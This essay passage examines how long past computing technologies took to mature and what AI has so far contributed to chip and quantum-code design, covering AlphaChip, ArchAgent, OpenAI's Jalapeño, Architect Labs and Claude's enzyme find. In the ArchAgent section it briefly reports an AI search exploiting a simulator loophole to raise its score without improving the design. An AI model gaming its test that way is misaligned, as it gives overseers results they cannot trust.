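The break came when computers switched to vacuum tubes. The Harvard Mark I of 1944, built from relays and other mechanical parts, could do about three additions per second. ENIAC, which was running by the end of 1945, used about 18,000 vacuum tubes and could do 5,000. The US Army had ordered it only two and a half years earlier. Its designers could move that fast because the radio industry already made tubes by the million, so they didn't have to invent a new component. A new kind of component can evidently bring a sudden jump in computing power if another industry already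 mass-produces it.

The curve is smoother after the war, partly because of how people choose computers. Buyers ignore a new device until it is about as good as the old one, so the changeover doesn't appear as a drop, and often not as a jump either. IBM's superconducting computer isn't on the graph because nobody could buy one. The scale also covers more than a trillionfold improvement, which makes a delay of a few years almost invisible. The curve shows that a successor arrived in time on a few occasions, but not why, and it is no guarantee that another will.

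### Slow thinking or slow physical work?

A large supply of capable AI researchers might have shortened these delays greatly if most of them came from the slow pace of human research, but would have helped less if they came from growing crystals, building machines and running experiments. One way to judge is to look at what ended each delay and ask whether someone could have had the same idea earlier with the equipment then available.

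The early ideas in quantum computing could clearly have come sooner. Nothing physical prevented someone from finding Shor's algorithm in 1985, when Deutsch described a universal quantum computer, or error-correcting codes soon afterwards. The arithmetic trick of 2024, which came 30 years after Shor's algorithm, could also have been found earlier. The integrated circuit may be another example, since Kilby built his with existing techniques. Even the oxide layer on silicon could have come sooner, because the furnaces already existed and Frosch found it by accident.

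Engineers working on EUV lithography, however, agreed on the main problem for years before they solved it, and they had to run a brighter light source to find out whether it would last. Similarly, theorists knew by 1996 that the error rate of qubits had to fall below a threshold, but getting there took almost three decades of work on materials, lasers and circuits. Better ideas would have saved some of that time, since some of it was spent on designs that failed, but researchers would still have needed time to make and cool each new chip.

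Neither explanation fits the FinFET very well. It took more than 20 years to go from the first working device to mass use, mainly because chipmakers didn't need it. Lack of demand also slowed the field-effect transistor, while urgent military demand sped up ENIAC and the integrated circuit. An AI company desperate for more compute might therefore move faster than the historical average even without better researchers.

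Of the five technologies in the table, two took longer to get from idea to working device, and three took longer to get from working device to mass production. Those three have the most recent working devices, which might mean that manufacturing has become harder relative to invention. But five cases are too few to establish a trend, and the dates depend on what counts as the first idea and as mass production. Dating the integrated circuit from 1949, when the German engineer Werner Jacobi applied for a patent on a kind of integrated circuit, would add three years to the time before a working device. Counting the field-effect transistor as mass-produced only from 1970 would add about six years to the time between its working device and mass production.

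The cases are not independent either, because four of them come from the same industry and shared much of its money, knowledge and equipment. None of them had a workforce that could double within months. The table also leaves out ideas that have not yet led to a working device, such as Drexler's molecular logic, which has lacked one since at least 1992. An average of the cases in the table will therefore understate the typical wait.

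## What AI has contributed to hardware so far

By late 2026, AI had improved circuits designed by people, and some of those improvements were in working chips. It had also written and checked entire designs, and AI agents had chosen the architecture of a processor that exists only in simulation. There is much less evidence that AI can propose a new physical basis for computing.

### How AlphaChip arranges a circuit

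The best-known AI tool for chip design is Google's AlphaChip, which places the largest parts of a circuit, called macros. Most macros are memories, and one block of a chip can contain hundreds of them, along with millions of small logic gates. Long wires between these parts slow the block down and waste energy. Engineers can spend weeks arranging a single block by hand.

Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described the method in *Nature* in 2021. They turned the task into a game on a grid. A neural network places one macro at a time, using a map of which parts connect to which. Once all the macros are in place, a conventional algorithm arranges the logic gates around them, and the program calculates a score:

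score = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density).

Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is, density measures how closely the parts sit together, and λ and γ set how much each counts. The program estimates the length of a wire by adding the width and height of the smallest rectangle that contains everything the wire connects. If the wire joins parts at grid positions (1, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 5), the rectangle is 3 squares wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. This method is rough but very quick, whereas a full analysis with commercial software can take hours.

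At first the network places macros roughly at random. Reinforcement learning then makes the choices that led to good scores more likely. Google trained the network on up to 20 blocks from its AI chips, called TPUs, before giving it new blocks. The 2021 paper claimed that the network could then arrange a new block in under six hours, at least as well as an engineer. In 2024, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaChip had arranged 25 blocks of its latest TPU, with wires on average 6.2% shorter than in layouts by human experts.

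Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* ranks AlphaChip as the least radical of the recent uses of AI in chip design because it does not determine what the chip does or how it works.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

Critics doubted that the neural network was better than older algorithms. In 2022, Satrajit Chatterjee and colleagues at Google wrote a paper arguing that simulated annealing did at least as well. Google declined to publish it, saying it did not meet the company's standards.

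In 2023, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, carried out the most thorough outside test. They rebuilt the parts of the code that Google had not released, then used publicly available circuits to compare Google's method with simulated annealing, a commercial tool from the software company Cadence, and layouts by human experts. Simulated annealing usually got better scores than Google's method, and the Cadence tool and human experts often produced better finished layouts. The score also did not reliably predict the speed and power use of a finished block.

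The San Diego team also found that Google's code started from rough positions generated by a commercial placement tool and produced worse layouts without them. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher who has worked for Synopsys, another maker of design software, argued in a 2023 review that the *Nature* paper had not disclosed this step. That year *Nature* cautioned in a note added to the paper that its performance claims were in question.

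Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They objected mainly that the San Diego team had not first trained the network on other blocks, although the method was designed to learn from earlier blocks. They said the team had also used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many GPUs, stopped training too early, and tested circuits for much older manufacturing technology. They added that leaving out the starting positions had made no difference in their own tests. The San Diego team answered that Google had not released a pre-trained network at the time of the experiments. *Nature* investigated, removed its warning and published an addendum to the paper in September 2024.

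The reply gives good reasons why AlphaChip might have done worse in San Diego than at Google, but it doesn't show that AlphaChip beats a well-tuned older algorithm given the same computing time. Google has used AlphaChip for several generations of TPUs, which is evidence that it is good enough for real products, but outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because Google keeps its circuits secret. The outcome matters fairly little for how fast hardware could improve. Simulated annealing is also a program, so a computer can do much of this job whichever method is better, and the possible gain is a few per cent of wire length.

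Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a start-up, Ricursive Intelligence, to automate the rest of chip design. Infobae reports that the company raised $335 million within months and reached a valuation of $4 billion, with Nvidia among its investors. Engineers normally divide a chip into dozens of blocks and optimise each separately, while Ricursive wants to optimise the whole chip at once. Goldie argues that if a new chip took a week to design instead of a year or two, companies could afford chips for many more purposes. Ricursive has not announced any production dates or contracts with manufacturers.

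### AlphaEvolve and ArchAgent

More recent systems use language models, which can rewrite a circuit as well as rearrange it. Engineers describe digital circuits in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which design software converts into gates and wires, so a language model that can edit programs can also edit chip designs.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, combines a language model with an automatic test. The model proposes changes to a piece of code, the test scores each version, and the model then works from the best ones. AlphaEvolve found some bits that an arithmetic circuit in a TPU did not need, and Google's engineers checked the change and put it into the design of an upcoming TPU. But Google DeepMind acknowledged that its ordinary design software had independently found the same saving at a later stage, so the chip probably gained little or nothing. AlphaEvolve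 added more to Google's computing capacity through software, by finding a rule for assigning jobs to computers that recovered 0.7% of the capacity in the company's data centres.

In *ArchAgent* (2026), Borivoje Nikolić, Sagar Karandikar and colleagues used AlphaEvolve on the harder problem of improving cache replacement policies. A cache is a small, fast memory where a processor keeps recently used data. When the cache is full, the processor has to discard something to make room, ideally the item it will need last. It can't know in advance which item that is, so it follows a replacement policy, a rule for guessing from past use. Computer architects have been improving these policies for decades.

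ArchAgent writes a new policy as C++ code, runs it in a processor simulator called ChampSim and measures how many instructions the simulated processor completes per clock cycle. Each policy could use at most 48 kilobytes for its own records, since a policy that stored everything would be too big to build (*ArchAgent v2*, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, the system took two days to find a policy 5.3% faster than the best earlier one on recordings of Google's multi-core workloads. On SPEC 2006, a set of test programs that researchers have used for about twenty years, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%. People had already done the most work on SPEC 2006, so the 5.3% gain may reflect how little attention the Google workloads had received as much as it reflects the AI's ability.

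These policies had not been through the rest of the design process, which may show that a clever rule is too slow or uses too much power as a circuit. An automatic test can also mislead the search. In one case the system exploited a loophole in the simulator, which raised the score without improving the design. Karandikar said that there was "still a lot of human guidance", with people supplying the general ideas and the model working out the details.

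### The circuits in OpenAI's Jalapeño

The strongest evidence from real silicon comes from Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, which is for inference only. People chose its architecture. AI helped turn it into circuits, and at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 OpenAI compared some of the results with versions by human engineers. Tom's Hardware lists these gains:

| Part of the chip | Gain over the human version |
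|---|---|
| Multiplier for 16-bit numbers | 56% |
| Dot-product circuit for 4-bit numbers | 21% |
| Accumulator for 32-bit numbers | 10% |
| Matrix units | 10% less area |
| Vector units | 8% less area |

The figures for the multiplier, dot-product circuit and accumulator refer to "PPA", short for power, performance and area, so they could mean a faster circuit, a smaller one or one that uses less energy.

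In November, OpenAI gave more detail. Its engineers had begun using its o3-mini model in early 2025. In one case, AI redesigned a multiplier to take up about 15% less area and finish in one clock cycle instead of two. The company estimated that its models had reduced logic gate area by 10% in the matrix unit and 13% in the vector unit, and said the changes worked in the manufactured chips. It did not explain why the vector figure was higher than the 8% it gave in August. One possible reason is that the later figure counts only logic gates.

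The effect on the whole chip is much smaller. Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out that the savings apply to individual blocks of logic. By the estimates quoted earlier for an H100, arithmetic uses about 150 of the 700 femtojoules per operation. If AI cut the energy of the arithmetic by 10%, the chip would save 15 femtojoules per operation, or about 2%.

OpenAI's models have also worked on circuits for Nvidia's competitor AMD. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 14% on parts of AMD's flagship GPU that engineers had already optimised heavily, and single-digit percentage improvements on parts of AMD's next CPU. The 14% figure is the best result, not the average. OpenAI describes the GPU result as about a year's progress in less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it has sent for manufacturing, which is a good sign that the results are real, because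 AMD would gain nothing from including useless changes.

Jalapeño is much better than these circuit savings alone would suggest. OpenAI claims in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that the chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems on three openly available models. OpenAI attributes this mainly to designing the chip, memory, network and software together, so that data travel less. In *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos confirmed in OpenAI's laboratory that the tests ran as claimed. But OpenAI supplied the numbers, and the tests used short, simple requests, which are easier to tune for than the work of AI agents.

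Shan and colleagues also think Jalapeño should be compared with Nvidia's Rubin rather than Blackwell, because it uses newer memory and will compete with Rubin. They found that Jalapeño still produced more text per megawatt than Rubin had in July, and about as much per dollar. The two chips use similar amounts of energy per arithmetic operation. The revised Jalapeño can do 13.4 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second at 700 watts, or 52 femtojoules per operation. Shan and colleagues' figures for a Rubin processor work out to between 51 and 66 femtojoules.

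AI may help more with the software for new chips than with the chips themselves. Every new architecture needs its own carefully tuned programs, and competitors' lack of them has long protected Nvidia. OpenAI says that, with AI writing the code, its team took two months to get good performance on Jalapeño from three models it had not originally planned to run there. For some parts of one model, the AI's programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those by human experts. If this holds more widely, a company could adopt an unfamiliar architecture without first spending years on software.

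### How fast OpenAI designed it

When OpenAI (2026) and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño in June, they said it had taken nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design is sent to the factory. They believed this was the fastest development of any advanced, high-performance custom chip. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months because they start in mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team.

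| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team |
| Early 2025 | Initial design begins, counting back nine months from tape-out |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| June 2026 | OpenAI and Broadcom unveil the chip |
| August 2026 | First performance results, with a revised version already in the fab |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment |
| 2027 | Production rises, with most of the output planned for late in the year |

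The two counts can both be right, since a new team has to decide what kind of chip it wants before starting on a detailed design, but they lead to different conclusions about AI. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* says it usually takes one and a half to two years to design such a chip from scratch. Nine months would be at most half the usual time, while 16 months would be only slightly less than the low end of that range.

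Factors other than AI also contributed to the speed. Broadcom, which turned the design into a physical layout, reuses much of its logic across customers' chips, which Tom's Hardware names as another way to shorten the work. Shan and colleagues see the schedule as proof that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit a very strong team, a lot of money and pragmatic design decisions. Nobody built the same chip without AI for comparison, so it is unknown how much time AI saved.

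Even on the shorter count, design took less time than everything that followed. If production goes to plan, most of the chips will come about two years after tape-out. On 1 December 2026, CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relayed a report, which Reuters could not verify, that OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of the chips in one data centre. Shan and colleagues put the power draw of a 128-chip system at roughly 160 kilowatts, so 300 megawatts would be enough for about 240,000 chips.

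### Writing and checking a whole design

Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, has given AI a larger role. Its first design, Redwood, is a small AI chip for robots and drones. Two people wrote the specification, and the company says its AI then produced and checked the entire design in under two weeks. The AI also wrote the chip's basic software.

Redwood does not yet exist as a chip of its own. Architect Labs runs the design on an FPGA, a programmable chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure to imitate another chip, usually at a much lower speed. The company's comparison with Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, therefore combines measurements and projections. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*, notes that the claimed advantage is a projection. The Russian article *ИИ сам спроектировал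 чип для ИИ* gives both sets of figures, for a language model with 600 million parameters:

| Hardware | Status | Tokens per second | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | Measured | 28 | 2.59 watts |
| Redwood on an FPGA | Measured | 12.1 | Not comparable |
| Redwood in Samsung's 8-nanometre process | Projected | 49 | 1.335 watts |

Redwood is projected to be 1.75 times as fast as the Jetson and 3.4 times as efficient. This assumes the design will run about four times faster in silicon than on the FPGA, where it ran at 250 megahertz. That speed is plausible for an 8-nanometre chip, but power use is harder to predict, and the efficiency claim depends on it. Architect Labs was working towards manufacture at TSMC, but in November 2026 Redwood still ran only on an FPGA, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*.

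A much simpler design has gone further. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends with AI agents, took a system from an empty folder to tape-out in five weeks. The chip went onto a shared production run, which splits the cost of manufacture among many small designs. The agents also wrote mathematical proofs that each layer of the system meets a stated standard, and a program checked the proofs. Expert teams took years to build earlier systems with proofs of this kind, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel. Saving this time matters because checking takes up much of the time in chip design, and engineers cannot fix an error in silicon with a software update.

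### Choosing an architecture

Architect Labs went further with Frostbite, a general-purpose processor it presented in November 2026. The company chose the programs the processor had to run well and the criteria for judging it. AI agents then read research papers, compared possible architectures, picked one and developed it into a complete layout for a 7-nanometre process.

Frostbite works on interaction nets, a model of computation from 1990. A program becomes a network of nodes, and the processor computes by repeatedly replacing pairs of connected nodes according to fixed rules. The pairs never overlap, so the processor can handle them in any order, or many at once, and always get the same answer. An ordinary processor needs complicated circuits to find which instructions it can run together. In one example, a search for ways to place five queens on a small chessboard takes 3,183 steps,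 but only 262 have to happen one after another, so about 12 steps can run at the same time on average.

After choosing the architecture, the agents proposed 58 changes, tested each one in a fast software model and then in the circuit design, and kept 37. Across 25 programs, the finished design did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a conventional processor core of similar size. The ratio was 6.02 for the ten programs that the agents used for tuning and 3.83 for the 15 that they had not seen. The lower figure is fairer, since a processor will mostly run programs that its designers never tested. Ratios for the unseen programs ranged from 1.15 to 23.

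All these figures come from simulation. Architect Labs has not named the conventional core, which is a simple design and much less powerful than the main cores in a laptop or server. The company threw away the agents' first attempt, a 141-page plan, because many of its numbers were physically impossible. The software model's early estimates of power use were wrong by as much as 250% until an automatic procedure corrected them against the circuit design. According to Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite*, the idea will probably suit specialised processors at first, because a general-purpose one would need a lot of new software.

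Frostbite is the clearest case so far of AI agents choosing an architecture, along with an unusual model of computation. But the agents took that model from the research literature, and the design uses ordinary CMOS. In one feature, idle parts of the chip take over work from busy ones. The company says no human specified this, but programmers have used the technique since the 1990s, and the agents may have reinvented it or known it from their training.

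OpenAI has tested the same ability on a smaller scale. It asked five of its models either to speed up two simple open-source processors or to design replacements from written requirements, and ran almost 10,000 attempts. For a given amount of computation, all five did better when they started from the requirements. OpenAI cautions that this may be partly because the new designs could leave out features of the originals that did not affect the score. Newer models did better than older ones, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best on both processors.

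### Error-correcting codes for quantum computers

AI has made a more surprising contribution to quantum computing. The surface code described earlier can need more than 1,000 physical qubits for each logical qubit. Quantum low-density parity-check codes, which are newer, need far fewer, but they require operations between distant qubits. Such operations are difficult with superconducting circuits, which are fixed in place, and easier with neutral atoms, which lasers can move.

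In 2026, physicists at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and Oratomic, a company several of them founded, used a language model to look for better codes of this kind. Each code in the family they searched is defined by a small table of whole numbers, which set how far the machine shifts lines of atoms before they interact. For one of the codes, the table has 3 rows and 7 columns, and each entry can be anything from 0 to 44, so there are 45²¹ possible tables, or about 5 × 10³⁴. Many of these are equivalent, but there are still far too many to try. A small change to the numbers can also make a code much better or worse.

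According to Quanta Magazine, Hsin-Yuan Huang and his students gave the model a mathematical description of the codes and let it search. It found one that needed only about four atoms per logical qubit, whereas a leading earlier code needed 12 and tolerated fewer errors. The physicists had already narrowed the problem to a promising family of codes, and Cain and colleagues call the method an "LLM-assisted heuristic computer search", so the model did not invent the idea. Quanta Magazine also credits the model with finding an efficient decoder, the program that works out which errors have occurred, but in the paper the decoder is a customised version of a published one.

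The strongest of the codes stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 atoms, or 3.6 atoms each. Its distance is at most 24, and a distance of 24 would let it correct any 11 errors. The true distance could be lower, because the team estimated it by searching for combinations of errors that the code would miss, and the search may have overlooked smaller ones. The complete computer design with this memory also needs atoms for checking errors and performing operations, which brings the total to 13,255, or about nine per logical qubit.

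Cain and colleagues claim that such a machine could break widely used encryption with far fewer qubits than earlier designs, if it had enough time:

| Target | Atoms | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit elliptic curve | About 10,000 | About 3 years |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | About 12,000 | 264 days |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | About 26,000 | 10 days |
| RSA-2048 | About 11,000 | About a century |
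| RSA-2048 | About 102,000 | 97 days |

In this version of the design, the attack takes 264 days because it needs 90 million Toffoli gates and each gate takes about a quarter of a second. Each gate requires about 253 rounds of error checks, and each round takes a millisecond. The faster versions save time by performing many gates at once.

Other physicists doubt the speed in particular. In each one-millisecond round, the machine would have to check for errors, interpret the results, correct the errors and replace any lost atoms. Recent experiments took several milliseconds per round on much smaller systems. Jeff Thompson, a physicist at Princeton University, called the assumptions about speed "aggressive". If a round took five milliseconds, the 10-day attack would take 50 days.

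It is also unclear whether the machine could run for long enough. A 10-day run requires 864 million rounds of error correction, and no group has kept error correction going for days. Mark Saffman of the University of Wisconsin–Madison wants to see a million rounds on 100 to 1,000 qubits first. The fastest versions are also hard to check because they depend on codes and methods that the team had not yet published in full. Mikhail Lukin of Harvard was less surprised and said the projections broadly matched what his group and others had estimated. All three critics have ties to rival companies that build neutral-atom computers, so they know the hardware well but have competing interests.

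IBM has run a similar search for a type of code that it plans to use in its own machines. According to Quantum Computing Report, a language model proposed algebraic formulas for codes, and a program in the style of AlphaEvolve tested them and developed the best ones further. The search found 465 new codes. One stores 50 logical qubits in 288 physical ones, while the previous record for this type was 16 logical qubits. But its distance is only 8, so it is only guaranteed to correct up to three errors.

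The result is less useful than the count of 465 suggests. Another of the codes stores 16 logical qubits in 288 physical ones with a distance of 12. IBM's best-known earlier code stores 12 logical qubits in 144 physical ones at the same distance, so two copies of it would store 24 in the same 288. The new code would be worth using only if it handled realistic noise better or were easier to build. IBM's researchers still have to find out how the codes perform on real hardware.

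Better codes still reduce the hardware a quantum computer needs. The Caltech code needs about a third as many atoms in the memory as the earlier code, without any improvement to the atoms or lasers. AI sped up the thinking needed to find the code, but it has not shortened the work of building a machine that can run it.

### Proposals for new physical devices

In most of these successes, a computer can test each proposal quickly. A simulator can measure a cache policy's performance in minutes, and a program can check a proof or look for weaknesses in a code. Markov, the critic of AlphaChip, told Tom's Hardware that a model needs a formal definition of what "best" means, and that without one engineers would "play whack-a-mole" with its mistakes. A new computing substrate is harder to test this way because simulations of unfamiliar materials and devices are slow and often unreliable.

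The best example of a computer proposing a new physical arrangement comes from quantum optics and predates large language models. In 2016, Mario Krenn and colleagues in Vienna presented MELVIN, a program that combines lasers, mirrors, crystals and other standard parts at random and calculates what each combination would do. It designed an experiment to produce a complex entangled state of three photons, which the physicists had not managed to do themselves. They built the experiment and reported in 2018 that it worked. The program could predict the outcome accurately because the physics of these parts is so well understood.

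New materials are a harder case. In 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of which should be stable. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the published predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Even a stable crystal is only a starting point for a computing device.

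## Whether a superhuman AI could invent a new substrate

No AI has yet proposed a new physical basis for computing that anyone has built. The argument that a far more capable one could do so soon has four premises:

1. Better substrates than silicon transistors are physically possible.
2. Finding one is mainly an intellectual task.
3. A superhuman AI would be better at that task than people are.
4. The experiments that even such an AI could not avoid are few enough to be done soon.

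The first three would be enough for a concept, but a working device also needs the fourth. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth.

### Whether there is anything better to find

Silicon uses far more energy than the minimum set by Landauer's limit, but the limit doesn't show how to build hardware that uses less. A replacement has to compete with silicon on energy, speed, size, reliability and cost all at once, and every candidate described above is worse than silicon on at least one of them. Perhaps nothing that chemistry allows does well on all five.

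The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which people often cite in reply, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would probably be enough to match the brain's abilities. At 20 watts, that is 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, only about seven times the efficiency of a Rubin data centre at 8-bit precision. Carlsmith's estimate could easily be off by a factor of 100 in either direction.

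A better reason for optimism is that chemists have explored so few of the possible materials. Eighty usable elements give about 1.6 million combinations of four, each with many possible proportions and structures, while only a few hundred thousand inorganic crystals are known. Nobody can prove that the unexplored materials include a better substrate, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if silicon, which industry learned to mass-produce in the 1960s, were the best possible one.

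### An AI with the physics of 1935

How much of an invention can come from thinking alone? Imagine a superhuman AI that has read the physics and mathematics published through 1935 and nothing later. No machine of that period could have run it, so suppose it can only exchange letters with the scientists of the day. Could it have conceived the quantum computer, and could it have made a transistor?

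Nearly all the quantum theory needed for quantum computing was in print by 1935. Textbooks by Paul Dirac (1930) and John von Neumann (1932) explain how amplitudes combine and how measurement turns them into probabilities. In 1935 Erwin Schrödinger gave the name "entanglement" to the link between particles that have no separate quantum states. Dirac had also remarked in 1929 that the laws behind chemistry were known but led to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". In 1981 Richard Feynman proposed simulating quantum systems with a computer that itself works by quantum mechanics, and his proposal did not depend on any new experiment.

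Shor's algorithm also uses old mathematics. Leonhard Euler knew in the eighteenth century that the remainders of successive powers repeat, and Joseph Fourier's way of breaking a signal into its frequencies dates from the early nineteenth. The biggest gap was in the theory of computation, because Alan Turing described his universal machine in 1936 and the study of how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem came decades later. The AI would have had to work out this theory and error-correcting codes for itself, but it could have done so without a laboratory.

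A superhuman AI could plausibly have conceived of quantum computing in 1935, 45 years before Benioff. Hindsight makes this look easier than it would have been. In a world without electronic computers, the AI would have needed a reason to consider the idea, and many other ideas would have seemed just as good.

A working quantum computer would have been much further off. The AI might have suggested using nuclear spins as qubits, since physicists already knew that a spin in a magnetic field has a few distinct states. But physicists had to find out by experiment how long a spin keeps its state in a given material, and they first did so in the 1940s. Ion traps, lasers and Josephson junctions all came after 1950.

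Lilienfeld had already patented the concept of the transistor, and in 1931 the British physicist Alan Wilson explained how impurities help a semiconductor conduct. In 1932 the Soviet physicist Igor Tamm calculated that electrons can become bound to the surface of a crystal. An AI that combined Tamm's calculation with Lilienfeld's patent might have warned that surface electrons would block the field effect. Bardeen worked this out only after the experiment at Bell Labs had failed.

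It could not have known how many electrons a real piece of silicon would trap, because that depends on how someone grows, cuts and cleans the crystal. Published measurements would have helped little, because samples were so impure that results for the same material varied widely. In 1931 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli even wondered in a letter whether semiconductors existed.

The AI could have proposed zone refining and derived the formula for its result. After one pass of the molten band, the concentration of an impurity at distance x from the start of the bar is

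C₀ × (1 − (1 − k) × e^(−k × x / L)),

where C₀ is the original concentration, L is the length of the molten band and k is the concentration in the freezing solid divided by that in the liquid. At the very start of the bar, this comes to k × C₀. If k is 0.1, a single pass removes 90% of the impurity there. For boron in silicon, k is about 0.8, so a pass removes only 20%, and manufacturers had to remove boron chemically instead. Nobody in 1935 could calculate these values of k reliably. Someone would have had to melt samples and measure them, one impurity at a time, and no chemist could yet detect one foreign atom in ten billion.

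Pure crystals may not have been necessary. In 1962 Paul Weimer of RCA made transistors by evaporating thin films of cadmium sulphide onto glass. The films consisted of many tiny crystals, not the single large one that other transistors needed, and physicists were already using vacuum evaporation in 1935. An AI that foresaw the purity problem might have steered its correspondents towards such films and got a working device well before 1947. They would still have had to find out by trial which compounds worked, and under what conditions.

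### Skills that nobody wrote down

The AI's letters would also have left out things that good experimenters know but don't write down. In the early 1970s, the British sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. He found none that succeeded using published articles alone. Every laboratory with a working laser had been in personal contact with people who had already built one, and even that was not always enough. Some builders did not know which details mattered, such as keeping certain wires short.

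An AI that learns from text misses the tacit skills that text leaves out. But the first person to build a device has no teacher, so it must be possible to acquire such skills by trial and error. Robots might lose less of what they learn than people do, because they can record every temperature and movement. A lack of tacit skill therefore slows invention more than it prevents it, and how much it slows invention depends on how many trials the AI needs.

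### Originality and the enzyme dispute

Present AI systems have mostly improved designs or searched within ideas that people supplied. It is unclear whether more of the same ability would lead to new ideas, even though a superhuman AI may seem by definition to be better at inventing than people are.

Mathematics provides the most encouraging evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic's language model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had together proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but the physics of a new device can't be checked this way.

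The evidence from biology is less clear. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system occurs in unusually large viruses that infect bacteria, and it includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The enzyme's gene sits next to a row of repeated DNA sequences, somewhat like those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes.

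Anthropic's scientists gave the AI agents five known reverse transcriptases and asked for interesting new ones. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. That is about 20,000 agent-hours, or ten working years if an agent worked at a person's pace. One agent then noticed the tandem repeat arrays. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search software would have missed them, because its programmers have to specify in advance what would count as new.

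Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a patent filing that covers them. He had also shared drafts of his dissertation and an unpublished manuscript with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

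Anthropic credits Claude with recognising the repeats and a second protein whose function is unknown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. The company never claimed that the enzyme itself was new. Mestre says his group had identified the repeats and the second protein more than a year earlier. Nobody has yet shown what the system does or that it can edit genes.

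Some people evidently knew about the find already. Another biologist, Seth Shipman, told the newspaper that many people in the field knew about these systems. The find does seem to have been new to the scientific literature, apart from whatever the patent filing disclosed. For judging what AI can do, however, it matters more whether the find was new to Claude. Yoon and colleagues' transcripts show Claude examining the DNA and recognising the unusual repeats, but they cannot rule out that something in the training data had made the model more likely to look there. If Anthropic's account is right, Claude took about a day to find a good part of what a specialist had found over several years. That would be impressive, but it would not show that an AI can find something no person has thought of.

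Anyone trying to predict whether AI will surpass human inventors has reason to care whether an AI's idea was already in someone's unpublished draft, though a company that just wants a better chip does not. A clean test would need a model that could not have seen the answer, like the imaginary AI of 1935. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained language models on text that ends in 1913, 1929 and several later years, but these models have four billion parameters, which is probably far too small for such a test.

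### How much a superior mind could learn from little evidence

Claude's agents found, in data from a 2022 study of infected bacteria, that the repeated sequences produced large amounts of RNA. They did not run a new experiment on the viruses. Scientists often leave this kind of information unused, and the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would extract vastly more of it.

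His essay *That Alien Message* (2008) describes a hypothetical world where the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to flicker in a pattern aimed at Earth. Over about a month and a half, astronomers record some four million bits. The bits form a picture, which they have ten years to study before the next one arrives. From the first few pictures, they work out that the senders live in a space with five dimensions, and they infer many of its physical laws. The aliens think far more slowly than the humans and never suspect how much they have revealed.

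Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near making efficient use of his data. He writes that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame, though perhaps not as the leading one. He doesn't claim that it could confirm the theory from the video. Over a fall of one metre, the predictions of general relativity and Newton's theory differ by roughly one part in 10¹⁶, a distance smaller than a proton, so no webcam could show which is right.

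That makes the essay a strong argument about concepts but a weaker one about devices, for a reason Yudkowsky himself gives. Data provide no information about a quantity they don't correlate with, and each additional bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. A video of an apple contains almost no information about how much sodium will get into a particular furnace.

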